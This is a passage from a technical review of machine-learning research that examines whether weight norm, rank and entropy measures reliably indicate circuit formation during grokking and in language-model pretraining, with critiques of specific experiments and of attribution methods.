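To interfere with this fall, they replaced each example's vector at every training step with

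$$0.9\,z_i + 0.1\,z_{\sigma(i)},$$

where $z_{\sigma(i)}$ belongs to another example in the same batch. All ten networks still grokked, but the average onset moved from 14,360 to 19,420 steps. In 30 further runs, they also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of the ordinary runs. Of these, 28 grokked, at an average of 22,664 steps. Truong and colleagues conclude that the collapse of entropy, and not the norm, is the main driver of generalization.

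I don't think the experiment supports that conclusion. If the two mixed examples are unrelated, mixing multiplies the covariance of the vectors by $0.9^2+0.1^2 = 0.82$ in every direction. The shares $p_k$ and the entropy stay the same, so mixing can affect entropy only by changing how the network trains. Mixing adds part of another example's logits to each answer, and this noise could slow learning for many reasons. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule out side effects on the gradients and the optimizer, so they call their evidence interventional rather than causal.

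The delay was larger in the norm-matched runs, so a difference in norm is not needed to explain the effect of mixing. But no reported condition used rescaling without mixing, so the rescaling itself may have contributed to the delay.

The threshold of 0.609 is also not a strict cutoff. It is an average of entropies at the onset, which ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some networks generalized before crossing it. And if mixing kept entropy above the threshold, as the paper describes, all ten mixed networks generalized without crossing it.

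A separate set of five runs is more useful for judging a proxy, because Truong and colleagues recorded entropy alongside a measure of circuit structure. They calculated how closely the ten strongest directions of the final vectors matched sines and cosines of the correct answer. This alignment rose from 0.12 at the start to about 0.62 at the onset while entropy fell, with an average correlation of −0.82. The result suggests that the rank of the activations declines while the circuit is forming, at least in this transformer, although any two quantities that change steadily in opposite directions will show a strong correlation.

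The paper's MLP, trained on arithmetic modulo 41, memorized its data, and its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the level at which the transformers generalized. Yet test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps, and the Fourier alignment never exceeded 0.052. The paper attributes this to the architecture, but that can't be the whole explanation, because MLPs in many other experiments do grok modular addition. The MLP is still a good negative control, because it compressed its activations drastically without having a circuit.

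### Low-rank decay

*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026) reports that pushing weights toward low rank makes grokking faster. The model is a two-layer transformer that normalizes its queries and keys, the vectors that determine where each attention head attends. Multiplying the query or key matrix by a positive constant therefore leaves the output unchanged. Ordinary weight decay only rescales these matrices, so it cannot simplify what they compute, although it can still affect the size of later updates relative to the weights.

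Low-rank decay shrinks the singular values by subtraction. If $W = U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, with the singular values on the diagonal of Σ, the update is

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\lambda\,\frac{\lVert W\rVert_F}{\lVert UV^\top\rVert_F}\,UV^\top.$$

The factor in front makes each step as long as a step of ordinary decay with the same λ, but the step subtracts the same amount from every singular value. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 10 and 1. Ordinary decay of 10% leaves 9 and 0.9, still in a ratio of 10 to 1. Subtracting 0.5 from each leaves 9.5 and 0.5, a ratio of 19 to 1, so weak directions disappear first.

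When trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 97, the network with low-rank decay passed 95% test accuracy within 3,000 steps, while the one with ordinary decay was still below 50%. The stable rank of the query and key matrices fell from about 35 to about 3 in the first 500 steps under low-rank decay, compared with about 25 under ordinary decay. Networks with low-rank decay also generalized over a wider range of training-set sizes and decay strengths.

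Li calls the paper a preliminary draft, gives no results over several seeds, and says that it does not establish a causal link between rank collapse and generalization. The comparison between ordinary and low-rank decay has other weaknesses. The decay parameters went up to only 0.05, while many grokking experiments use 1, so ordinary decay may have performed poorly because it was too weak. Ordinary decay also acted on almost all the weights, whereas low-rank decay acted only on the attention and MLP matrices, not the embedding.

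A low rank in the query and key matrices is a doubtful sign of a circuit, because the architecture alone can produce it. In Mehendale and Chopra's one-layer transformers, the query matrix ended with rank 4 in every run they examined, including those that never generalized. Only the last position affects the output in these models, and it always holds the equals sign, so each of the four heads needs just one query. A two-layer transformer is less restricted.

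### Whether the results conflict

Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what each experiment changed. Mehendale and Chopra restricted the embedding or the MLP's input weights from the start. Kazanskii penalized activations after memorization, and Li penalized attention and MLP weights in a model whose normalization weakens ordinary weight decay. The mixing experiment added noise to the final activations and did not fix their rank. A hard limit on the embedding could block the search for a circuit while gentler pressure on other parts of the network speeds it up.

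The results on soft pressure toward low rank still conflict somewhat. The transformer grokked later when its embedding was factorized, which turned weight decay into a strong nuclear-norm penalty, but Li's networks grokked earlier with a similar penalty on other matrices. Li's weak baseline could explain the difference, as could the normalization or the choice of matrices. Comparing low-rank decay on the embedding with ordinary weight decay of the usual strength would be a fairly direct test.

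All these experiments use test accuracy as the measure of success. None reports whether the intervention changed when the key-frequency part of the logits appeared, so they can't show whether low rank affects circuit formation or only the cleanup that follows. They do show that forcing a matrix to low rank does not reliably produce a circuit, and that a network can have a low-rank embedding or very compressed activations without one.

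### Transformers that memorize and stop there

Seven of Mehendale and Chopra's transformers fitted their training data within 250 steps but did not reach 95% test accuracy by step 25,000. One used the usual weight decay of 1, and the other six used 0.1 or 0.3, with three seeds at each value.

After the early decay of the starting weights, the effective rank of $W_{in}$ fell by 60% in the networks that grokked and by 15 to 23% in those that did not. Its steepest decline was also two to five times as fast in the grokked networks. A large, steep fall in the effective rank of $W_{in}$ is therefore a reasonably specific sign that the network is generalizing, but a modest fall does not indicate generalization.

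The embedding is much less informative. The table shows how many singular directions account for 99% of each matrix's sum of squared singular values at the end of training.

| Matrix | Grokked (mean) | Not grokked, decay 1 | Not grokked, decay 0.3 | Not grokked, decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 30 | 42 | 34–37 | 43–44 |
| $W_{in}$ | 18 | 68 | 73–77 | 81–84 |
| $W_{out}$ | 12 | 62 | 61–65 | 78–79 |
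| $W_U$ | 24 | 62 | 62–65 | 72–73 |

The networks that never grokked have at least three and a half times as many directions in $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ as the average grokked network, so these matrices clearly separate the two groups. For the embedding, the ranges nearly touch. The grokked networks have a standard deviation of 4, so the failed network with 34 directions is within their normal spread. For a rank measure that takes little compute, the MLP's weights are therefore a better choice than the embedding in this transformer.

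Counting only the embedding directions that the outputs depend on gives a better comparison between networks that grokked and those that never did. That count was about nine in grokked networks 3,000 steps after the onset, and between 23 and 38 at the end of training in networks that never grokked.

Only the network with a decay of 1 is a matched control, because weaker decay raises the rank by itself. At step 5,000, before any network had generalized, $W_{in}$ had about 74 directions at a decay of 1, 92 at 0.3 and 113 at 0.1. The seven networks are also not pure memorizers. Their test accuracy ended between 2 and 13%, while guessing gives 1%, so some of them may have been on their way to generalizing late. Networks trained on random labels avoid this ambiguity, but Mehendale and Chopra had none for the transformer.

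### Periodic weights without generalization

The same controls undermine the inverse participation ratio, a measure that seems more directly related to the circuit. For each hidden unit of the MLP, one takes the Fourier transform of the input weights, scales the result to length 1, and sums the fourth powers of the amplitudes. The ratio is 1/2 for a unit tuned to a single frequency and about 0.02 to 0.03 for weights without structure. For the transformer, Mehendale and Chopra applied the measure to the embedding.

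They tested it as an alarm that goes off when the value exceeds its average over an early period by three standard deviations. With an early period of 2,500 or 5,000 steps, the alarm preceded the onset in all 15 MLPs and all 14 transformers tested. It also went off in all five MLPs trained on random labels and in all seven transformers that never grokked. In the MLPs, it usually went off as soon as the early period ended, however long that period was, so its lead time was an artifact of the period chosen.

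An alarm of this kind shows only that the weights have become more periodic than they were early in training, and they may not be very periodic. The final level might still separate the groups. But rising Fourier concentration in the weights is not enough to conclude that an addition circuit is forming, because it also occurs with random labels, which contain no addition to learn.

Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of measure, period and threshold on the MLP. One, which used the size of the gradient with a period of 5,000 steps, gave early warning in every successful run without a false alarm. Because they tried so many combinations, they treat this result as exploratory.

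### A count that fell because margins grew

A direction count can also be misleading in a network that does generalize. In the MLP, the number of top singular directions needed to keep 99% of the test accuracy fell from about 110 around the onset of generalization, at step 12,500, to 65 at step 20,000. This made it look as if the circuit had shrunk right after the network learned to generalize.

The output direction count, which allows the outputs to change by at most 10%, was about 122 both shortly before the onset and at step 20,000. Over the same period, the median margin between the correct output and the highest wrong one rose from 0.105 to 0.470. If deleting some directions lowers the correct output by 0.15 and raises the highest wrong one by 0.15, the margin shrinks by 0.3. That flips the prediction when the margin is 0.105 but not when it is 0.470, even though the deletion changes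 the outputs by the same amount.

Later the accuracy-based count went back up, reaching 89 at step 100,000, while effective rank fell from 114 to 104. Two measures that researchers might both describe as the dimension of the solution thus moved in opposite directions. The cause lies in the squaring activation. If a unit's input is a strong part $h_{top}$ plus a weak part $h_{rest}$, then deleting the weak part changes the unit's output by

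$$2h_{top}h_{rest}+h_{rest}^2.$$

Deleting the weak directions had a larger effect as the strong ones grew by about half, even though the weak ones hardly changed. With only the top 65 directions kept, accuracy was 99% at step 20,000 and 58% at the end.

The high output count is due to the squared-error loss. The target, 1 for the correct answer and 0 elsewhere, contains all 97 Fourier components in equal amounts. For a network that matches its targets, leaving out a single frequency changes the outputs by $\sqrt{2/97}$, about 14%, which exceeds the 10% limit. Cross-entropy only requires the correct logit to be the highest, and MLPs trained with it ended at 70 to 81 directions, although their count was about 120 just after the onset.

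The margin does not distort the transformer's numbers in the same way. At the end of training, the accuracy-based and output-based counts for its embedding, MLP and unembedding matrices were both between about 8 and 13.

### A late fall in rank set by the optimizer

The late decline in the MLP's effective rank, from about 115 to 104, turned out to depend on a setting that few people would think to report. AdamW divides each weight's average gradient m by the square root of its average squared gradient v, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero:

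$$\text{update} \propto \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}.$$

Normally ε, here $10^{-8}$, is negligible, but after the network has generalized under squared error, its gradients become so small that $\sqrt v$ is below ε for at least 87% of the weights. The update is then close to m/ε, which is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of $10^{-3}/10^{-8} = 10^5$. Under these updates, the largest singular value of the first layer doubled while the weaker directions kept their size. This growth lowered the effective rank and raised the weight norm.

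Mehendale and Chopra confirmed this by continuing three of the runs from step 20,000 to step 100,000 with different optimizers, keeping the shrinkage from weight decay the same at each step. Test accuracy stayed at 100% in all of them.

| Continuation | Effective learning rate | Norm of first layer | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, step 20,000 | – | 726 | 115.1 |
| AdamW, ε = $10^{-6}$ | $10^3$ | 658 | 117.8 |
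| Gradient descent | $10^3$ | 662 | 117.8 |
| AdamW, ε = $10^{-7}$ | $10^4$ | 775 | 114.8 |
| AdamW, ε = $10^{-8}$ | $10^5$ | 1,040 | 104.8 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | $10^5$ | 1,093 | 103.8 |
| AdamW, ε = $10^{-9}$ | at most $10^6$ | 1,582 | 94.7 |

With ε = $10^{-6}$, the norm falls and the rank rises slightly, while with ε = $10^{-9}$, the norm more than doubles and the rank falls by 18%. All the networks started from the same generalizing weights and still solved the task perfectly, so neither proxy indicates here whether a network has a circuit.

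Weight decay made this fall in rank much smaller, which is unexpected if one assumes that it always lowers rank. Effective rank dropped by 14.9% after the onset without weight decay, but by only 0.5% with a decay of 0.1, because the decay restrained the growth of the strongest directions. The timing of the onset hardly changed.

The optimizer effect also weakens the MLP's negative control. Effective rank fell by 1.1% in the five networks with random labels and by 10.5% in those that grokked, but this difference may not mean that compression is specific to generalization, because the random-label networks ended with only 84% training accuracy. A network that still makes many errors on its training data has larger gradients, so ε probably never came to dominate its updates, and that alone would explain why the late fall is missing. A better control would memorize all its random labels and then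 train until its gradients were as small as those of the networks that grokked.

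## Evidence from other tasks and from language models

The best measures of circuit formation in modular arithmetic require knowing the circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes grokking as the setting where such measures have worked most completely. For most other tasks, nobody has worked out the mechanism, so researchers can compare norm or rank only with test accuracy or a partial measure of structure.

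Restricted and excluded loss carry over to tasks with a simple known rule. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), the correct answers form a checkerboard on a 48 by 48 grid of inputs, so the outputs can be split into a checkerboard part and a remainder. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) instead uses measures that require no analysis of the task. These reportedly reveal hidden progress on sparse parity, modular addition and group composition, but they are harder to relate to the algorithm the network has learned.

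### A rising norm on handwritten digits

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, tested whether an image classifier needs a falling norm to grok. The network was a three-layer ReLU MLP that learned to recognize handwritten digits from 1,000 images, starting from weights eight times their usual size. In ordinary training with a weight decay of 0.01, it grokked while its norm fell. Golechha then changed the loss to

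$$L' = L-\delta\sum_i w_i^2,\qquad \delta = 2\times10^{-10},$$

which rewards large weights. The network still grokked, but this time its norm kept rising.

AdamW can magnify even a δ this small. The extra term adds $-4\times10^{-10}\,w$ to the gradient of a weight w. Once the other gradients have almost vanished, AdamW divides this by little more than its constant ε, usually $10^{-8}$. Each step then enlarges the weight by $0.04\,\eta w$, where η is the learning rate, while weight decay shrinks it by only $0.01\,\eta w$. Mehendale and Chopra found the same sensitivity to ε in their MLP. Because of it, the extra term would matter mostly after the network has fitted its training data.

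Golechha concludes that the norm does not cause grokking. The run shows that grokking can happen without a falling norm, as it did in the modular-arithmetic runs without weight decay. The norm could still affect timing, because a network whose norm rises might have generalized sooner with a lower norm. The paper is also inconsistent about the loss, which is cross-entropy in the text and squared error in the list of settings.

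Golechha proposes three replacements for the norm: the share of activations near zero, the "absolute weight entropy" and the "approximate local circuit complexity". The weight entropy is

$$-\sum_{i}|w_i|\ln|w_i|,$$

and it fell sharply during generalization whether the norm was rising or falling. Part of this may be an artifact of the formula. The function $-x\ln x$ peaks at x ≈ 0.37, so the sum can fall both when weights shrink below that value and when they grow above it. Unlike the entropy in effective rank, it also changes when all the weights are multiplied by a constant.

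The complexity measure is the change in the network's output probabilities after randomly setting 10% of a layer's weights to zero. It measures how robust the outputs are to removing weights and, despite its name, doesn't identify a circuit. Golechha also trained a recurrent network to classify film reviews, the paper's only text task. The norm fell as that network generalized, so the task doesn't provide a second example of grokking with a rising norm.

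### Feature rank in deeper networks

In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) compared norm and rank on the same digits. They trained MLPs with 4, 8 and 12 layers, using squared error, large initial weights and, in most runs, a weight decay of 0.01. At each depth, they compared two networks trained on different numbers of images. The two generalized differently, but their norm curves largely overlapped and declined smoothly, with no visible sign of either transition.

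The two networks differ only in training set size, and they generalize at different times even though their norm curves overlap. In the modular-arithmetic MLPs of Truong and colleagues, training set size hardly affected the norm at the onset of generalization. If the same were true here, overlapping norm curves would mean that both networks generalize at the same time, so that regularity apparently does not extend to image classifiers.

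Fan and colleagues measured the rank of each layer's activations, which they call feature rank. They counted the singular values of the activations' covariance matrix that were above a very small cutoff. In 12-layer networks trained on fewer images, feature rank began to fall at about the time test accuracy began to rise, well after the networks had fitted their training data.

With more training images, the 12-layer network's test accuracy rose in two separate surges. Feature rank fell from the start of training, rose during the first surge and fell again during the second. The direction of change in rank alone therefore does not show whether the network is generalizing.

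Comparing networks of different depths is even less reliable. With 5,000 training images, feature rank was below 300 (out of a possible 400) in one layer of the 4-layer network, three layers of the 8-layer network and six layers of the 12-layer network. The deeper networks also took longer to generalize, so counting low-rank layers would make the slowest network look the most advanced.

Fan and colleagues call feature rank a more promising indicator than the weight norm, and it is within a single run. But they did not isolate a circuit, and the rank of hidden activations differs from embedding rank. Their results favor tracking activations over the total norm but provide little evidence about embedding rank.

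### Sorting lists

A small transformer that sorts lists allows a closer look at rank, because much of its mechanism is directly visible in its attention matrices. The model has one attention layer and learns to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. In each head, the QK matrix determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV matrix determines how an attended token changes the logits.

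With one head, layer normalization and weight decay, the model sorted perfectly by about step 100. Around step 1,000, the OV matrix developed a more regular striped pattern and the summed rank of the QK and OV matrices fell, but accuracy did not change. As in modular arithmetic, the rank fell after the network had learned the task. With two heads, the rank fell similarly while each head came to handle its own ranges of numbers.

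The rank measure fails in the variant without weight decay. Its two heads still specialized in different ranges of numbers, but the summed rank stayed constant throughout training. The same happened in a variant with neither weight decay nor layer normalization.

One possible reason is that the measure counts every singular value above a small cutoff. Without weight decay, the random starting weights would then persist and keep each matrix at its maximum rank of 48, the internal dimension of a head.

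Removing only layer normalization caused the opposite problem. The summed rank fell steeply around step 100, when the model could not yet sort, and rose very slightly when the model found its solution much later. After 60,000 steps the model sorted with about 90% accuracy. Treating the early fall as a sign of circuit formation would have dated the circuit tens of thousands of steps too early.

### Brackets and commands

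In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) reports a late change in the singular values of attention weights on two other tasks. In the first, based on the Dyck language of balanced brackets, a transformer predicts how many brackets are open at each position in a string. In the second, SCAN, a model translates short commands into sequences of actions.

Xu tracked the spectral gap of the query matrix, which is the difference between its two largest singular values, $\sigma_1-\sigma_2$. A matrix dominated by one direction has a large gap. The gap began at about 0.03 on both tasks and was still small when test accuracy reached 95%. It then kept growing for thousands of steps, reaching up to 1.89 on the bracket task and between 0.19 and 0.62 on SCAN.

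In one bracket run, accuracy passed 95% at step 600. By step 20,000, the second singular value had fallen from about 1.36 to less than 0.001, leaving a matrix of almost exactly rank one. Weight decay alone could have caused this, since at Xu's learning rate of 0.001 and decay of 1, a direction that receives no gradient shrinks by that factor in about 7,200 steps. Xu also concludes that the compression results from weight decay acting on a network that has already generalized.

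The evidence comes from only three seeds per task, and the exact order of events depends on the definition of grokking. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu uses a stricter criterion that requires at least 98% accuracy at three consecutive evaluations. By that criterion, the same bracket run grokked at step 2,900 instead of 600.

The runs that did not generalize kept a small gap, at most 0.14 for brackets and 0.033 for SCAN. These control runs also had no weight decay, so they can't show whether the gap depends on generalization or only on weight decay. A network that keeps memorizing under strong weight decay would be a better control.

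### Norm and tree structure in grammar tasks

The norm has a further limitation as a proxy in transformers, where attention has to bring the relevant tokens together before the MLP can combine them. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) argues that an MLP with a suitable norm and useful features still cannot generalize if attention does not deliver the right tokens. Grammar tasks depend heavily on attention because the words that determine an answer can be far apart.

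Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, compared weight norm with a measure of grammatical structure in such tasks. One task is to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that can bark has slept", English moves "has", the auxiliary of the main clause, to the front, even though "can" comes earlier. The training sentences fit both this rule and the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary, so only the test sentences show which rule the model has learned.

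Murty and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers, using ten seeds per depth. Models of intermediate depth usually learned the correct rule, long after mastering sentences like those in training. The shallowest and deepest models rarely or never learned it. Yet the norm per layer grew in all the models they tracked, and it grew largest in the shallow models, which never generalized.

Their alternative, tree-structuredness, measures how closely a model's internal computation can be approximated by one that combines words into phrases along the branches of a tree. On both grammar tasks they analyzed, the score was highest at the depth that generalized best. A useful proxy should identify that depth, but the weight norm did not.

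Tree-structuredness is also an imperfect measure of the mechanism. It rose during training in every model, including those that failed to generalize, and the trees recovered from all the models approached correct grammar. A rising score therefore does not show that a model will generalize, and neither did increasingly periodic weights in the random-label networks. The final level was more informative, but Murty and colleagues plotted only three depths for each task.

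### How researchers track circuits in language models

A language model learns many tasks at once, and no short list of key frequencies defines its circuits, so researchers choose a task and search for the components that support it. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did this throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of language models with 154 public checkpoints each.

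One of their four tasks is indirect object identification. After a sentence such as "Anna and Tom came home, and Tom gave a book to", the model should prefer "Anna" to "Tom". The difference between the two names' logits measures how well it does. Replacing the second "Tom" with "Anna" produces a corrupted prompt for which the correct answer is "Tom".

At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much the result would change if each connection between components carried activations from the corrupted prompt. They kept the highest-scoring connections and looked for the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. Testing a circuit means running the original prompt while feeding corrupted activations into every connection outside it. If the model still gives the right answer, the circuit is faithful, meaning it can produce the behavior largely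 on its own.

The components emerged at similar times in models of different sizes. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, appeared soon after about 2 billion training tokens in most models. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens.

Later in training, different attention heads performed the same tasks. In the 160-million-parameter model, one name-mover head acquired its function after about 4 billion tokens and lost it at 30 billion. Toward the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost that function just as another head took it on, and the model's performance stayed stable.

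To check whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues used path patching, which disrupts one group of components but lets the effect reach the output only through another chosen group. For each step of the algorithm, they calculated

$$\frac{\text{effect of disrupting the expected heads}}{\text{effect of disrupting everything that could influence that step}}.$$

These shares were mostly above 50% and did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. So the algorithm for identifying the indirect object remained stable even as its components changed. Tigges and colleagues caution that this may not hold for more complex tasks, which allow more solutions.

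### Induction heads that come and go

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined this turnover in three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Xu gave each model 2,000 sequences of random tokens. In each sequence, a token A appears followed by B, and A appears again at the end. An induction head should attend from the second A back to B. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if it attended to B at least 50 times as strongly as to a typical other position.

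Xu measured the overlap between the circuit when it first appeared and the final circuit by dividing the number of heads in both by the number in either. The overlap was 0.33 in Pythia, 0.33 in OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. A low overlap can result from added heads alone, as in OLMo, where all the early heads remained. In OLMoE, however, the two strongest early heads fell from more than 150 times the baseline to three times or less.

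Each model was trained only once, so different heads might leave and join the circuit in another run. The evidence for turnover itself is stronger, because the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu changed the selectivity threshold, and Tigges and colleagues saw similar changes in other circuits.

### Why one global value misses the turnover

If two heads in the same layer swap all their weights, this does not change the total norm, the effective rank of any of the layer's weight matrices, or the function the model computes. When one head takes over another's role in a real model, the weights are not swapped exactly, but the norm and effective rank can still stay almost the same. The embedding rank need not change, since the handover happens in the attention layers.

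The circuit is also tiny compared with the model. Each head in Pythia 1B has about 2.1 million weights, or 0.2% of the total. If weights start at a similar average size across the model, and those in the three heads of the final induction circuit double, the total norm rises by only about 0.9%. Changes elsewhere could easily hide this. But in the one-layer modular-addition transformer, the circuit uses much of the network, so its growth and the cleanup that follows can noticeably change the norm.

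Some changes outside the circuit are very large. As these models train, many heads become attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. In OLMo, sinks made up 7% of all heads after 117 billion tokens and 70% after 264 billion. The induction circuit had already reached its final size of three heads by 23 billion tokens. If a global norm or rank changed sharply while the sinks were forming, using that change to date the induction circuit would give the wrong time.

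A stable weight norm or embedding rank could still accompany a stable ability, since the turnover in heads leaves performance largely intact. But it gives no reason to think that the same heads are responsible, which matters to a researcher who wants to edit or monitor those heads.

### Rank measured beside an induction circuit

Few published studies appear to compare norm or rank with a circuit measure during language-model pretraining. Xu's study of the three models does so in an exploratory analysis. For each head, Xu measured the stable rank of the weights that write its output, their largest singular value, and another measure of how evenly their singular values are spread. None of the three measures predicted how selective the head was for induction, with all correlations between −0.29 and 0.29.

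This analysis examines individual heads, so it doesn't test the total norm or the embedding rank, and it uses attention patterns instead of logit attribution. But if a head's own weight spectrum is a poor indicator of whether the head performs induction, a single value for the whole model is unlikely to be a better one.

The rank of a head's outputs was more informative about timing. Xu measured it over the 2,000 sequences with what the paper calls a participation ratio, which uses the squared form of effective rank and differs from Kazanskii's participation ratio. In Pythia's strongest induction head, the value rose from 2.6 after 0.13 billion tokens to 27 after 0.54 billion. The head's selectivity was only 3.9 times the baseline at 1.07 billion tokens but had reached 172 times the baseline at 6.3 billion.

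Xu describes this as a twelvefold lead in training tokens. The true lead may be much smaller, because the series has no checkpoint between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens. In a separate measurement in the same paper, at about 2.1 billion tokens, one head in this model was already 125 times as selective as the baseline. If it was the same head, the lead is only about fourfold.

The usual proxy is a fall in effective rank, which occurs in modular addition as the network discards directions it no longer needs. Here the rank rose as a head began to produce more varied outputs. The rise was not specific to induction. When Xu ranked heads by this quantity over all of training, future sinks and general-purpose heads in the first two layers placed above the induction heads. A high value therefore suggests that a head has begun to specialize, but it does not identify the head's function.

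### The limits of direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution misses components that matter mainly because later components depend on their output. This limits its use as an alternative to weight norm and embedding rank, even if those are poor proxies for circuit formation in language models.

In the circuit that Tigges and colleagues found for identifying indirect objects, induction heads pass information to S-inhibition heads. In the larger models, heads that detect repeated tokens do this too. The S-inhibition heads steer the name-mover heads away from the repeated name, and the name-mover heads then write the other name to the output.

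Suppose the name movers raise the correct name's logit by 3 relative to the other name's, and the S-inhibition heads have no direct effect on either logit. Direct attribution assigns 3 to the name movers and 0 to the S-inhibition heads. But if disrupting the S-inhibition heads makes the name movers copy both names equally, the logit difference falls to 0, so the total effect of the S-inhibition heads is also 3.

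This also affects estimates of when the circuit forms. A curve of direct contributions shows when the circuit's last step appears, and in many Pythia models the induction heads emerged before the name movers. A proxy that changed with the induction heads would therefore seem to change before the circuit began to form, when it had actually changed with the circuit's first step.

Studies of larger and more specialized models give similar evidence. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) examined how the language model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions and found that the total effects of its components correlated only somewhat with their direct effects. In 2026, researchers applied direct logit attribution to a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits given data. The circuits they obtained were unfaithful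 unless they kept nearly all the components.

### Checking attribution by ablation and patching

Ablation measures a component's total effect by removing its output, usually by replacing it with zero or an average. Patching replaces the component's output with its output on another prompt, such as one with the names swapped. In both cases the rest of the model runs as usual, so the change in the logits includes effects that pass through later components. If a component has a large direct contribution but removing it changes nothing, either it was not needed or other components compensated.

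Xu's ablations show how much this can change the conclusions. Xu set the outputs of selected heads to zero and measured how often the model still ranked the correct token first. The table shows results at the final checkpoints. The heads in the first three rows had lost much or all of their early induction attention pattern, while the head in the last row never had it.

| Heads removed | Model | What the heads now do | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
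|---|---|---|---|
| Three former induction heads | Pythia 1B | Attend to the first token | +0.3 |
| One former induction head | OLMoE | Attends to the first token | −0.3 |
| One former induction head | OLMoE | Finds earlier copies of a token | −3.1 |
| One head that was never an induction head | OLMoE | Finds earlier copies of a token | −3.2 |

The heads that became attention sinks were no longer part of the circuit. The heads that find earlier copies of a token were still needed, because a model has to locate the first A before it can copy the B that followed it. Searching only for the copying pattern misses these heads, much as direct logit attribution misses the early steps of the indirect-object circuit.

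The final models ranked the correct token first in only about 4 to 5% of these artificial sequences, so a loss of 3.2 points removes most of that ability. With such a low baseline, removing unrelated heads can also shift accuracy by several points. Xu therefore compared each ablation with the removal of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. For the head in the last row, the random removals lowered accuracy by about 0.5 points on average, so its effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

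Removing a component tests whether the model needs it, while the faithfulness test of Tigges and colleagues checks whether a set of components is enough to do the task. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if two heads do the same job, removing either may change little because the other compensates, so ablation can understate a head's normal contribution. Tigges and colleagues suspect that this kind of compensation also helps keep performance stable as heads change roles.

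Both tests also depend on what replaces the original activations. An output of zero may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive, so some of the loss in performance can come from the replacement itself. Activations from a corrupted prompt that differs only in the relevant names are more realistic, but using them will not reveal components that do the same thing for both prompts, even if the task depends on those components.
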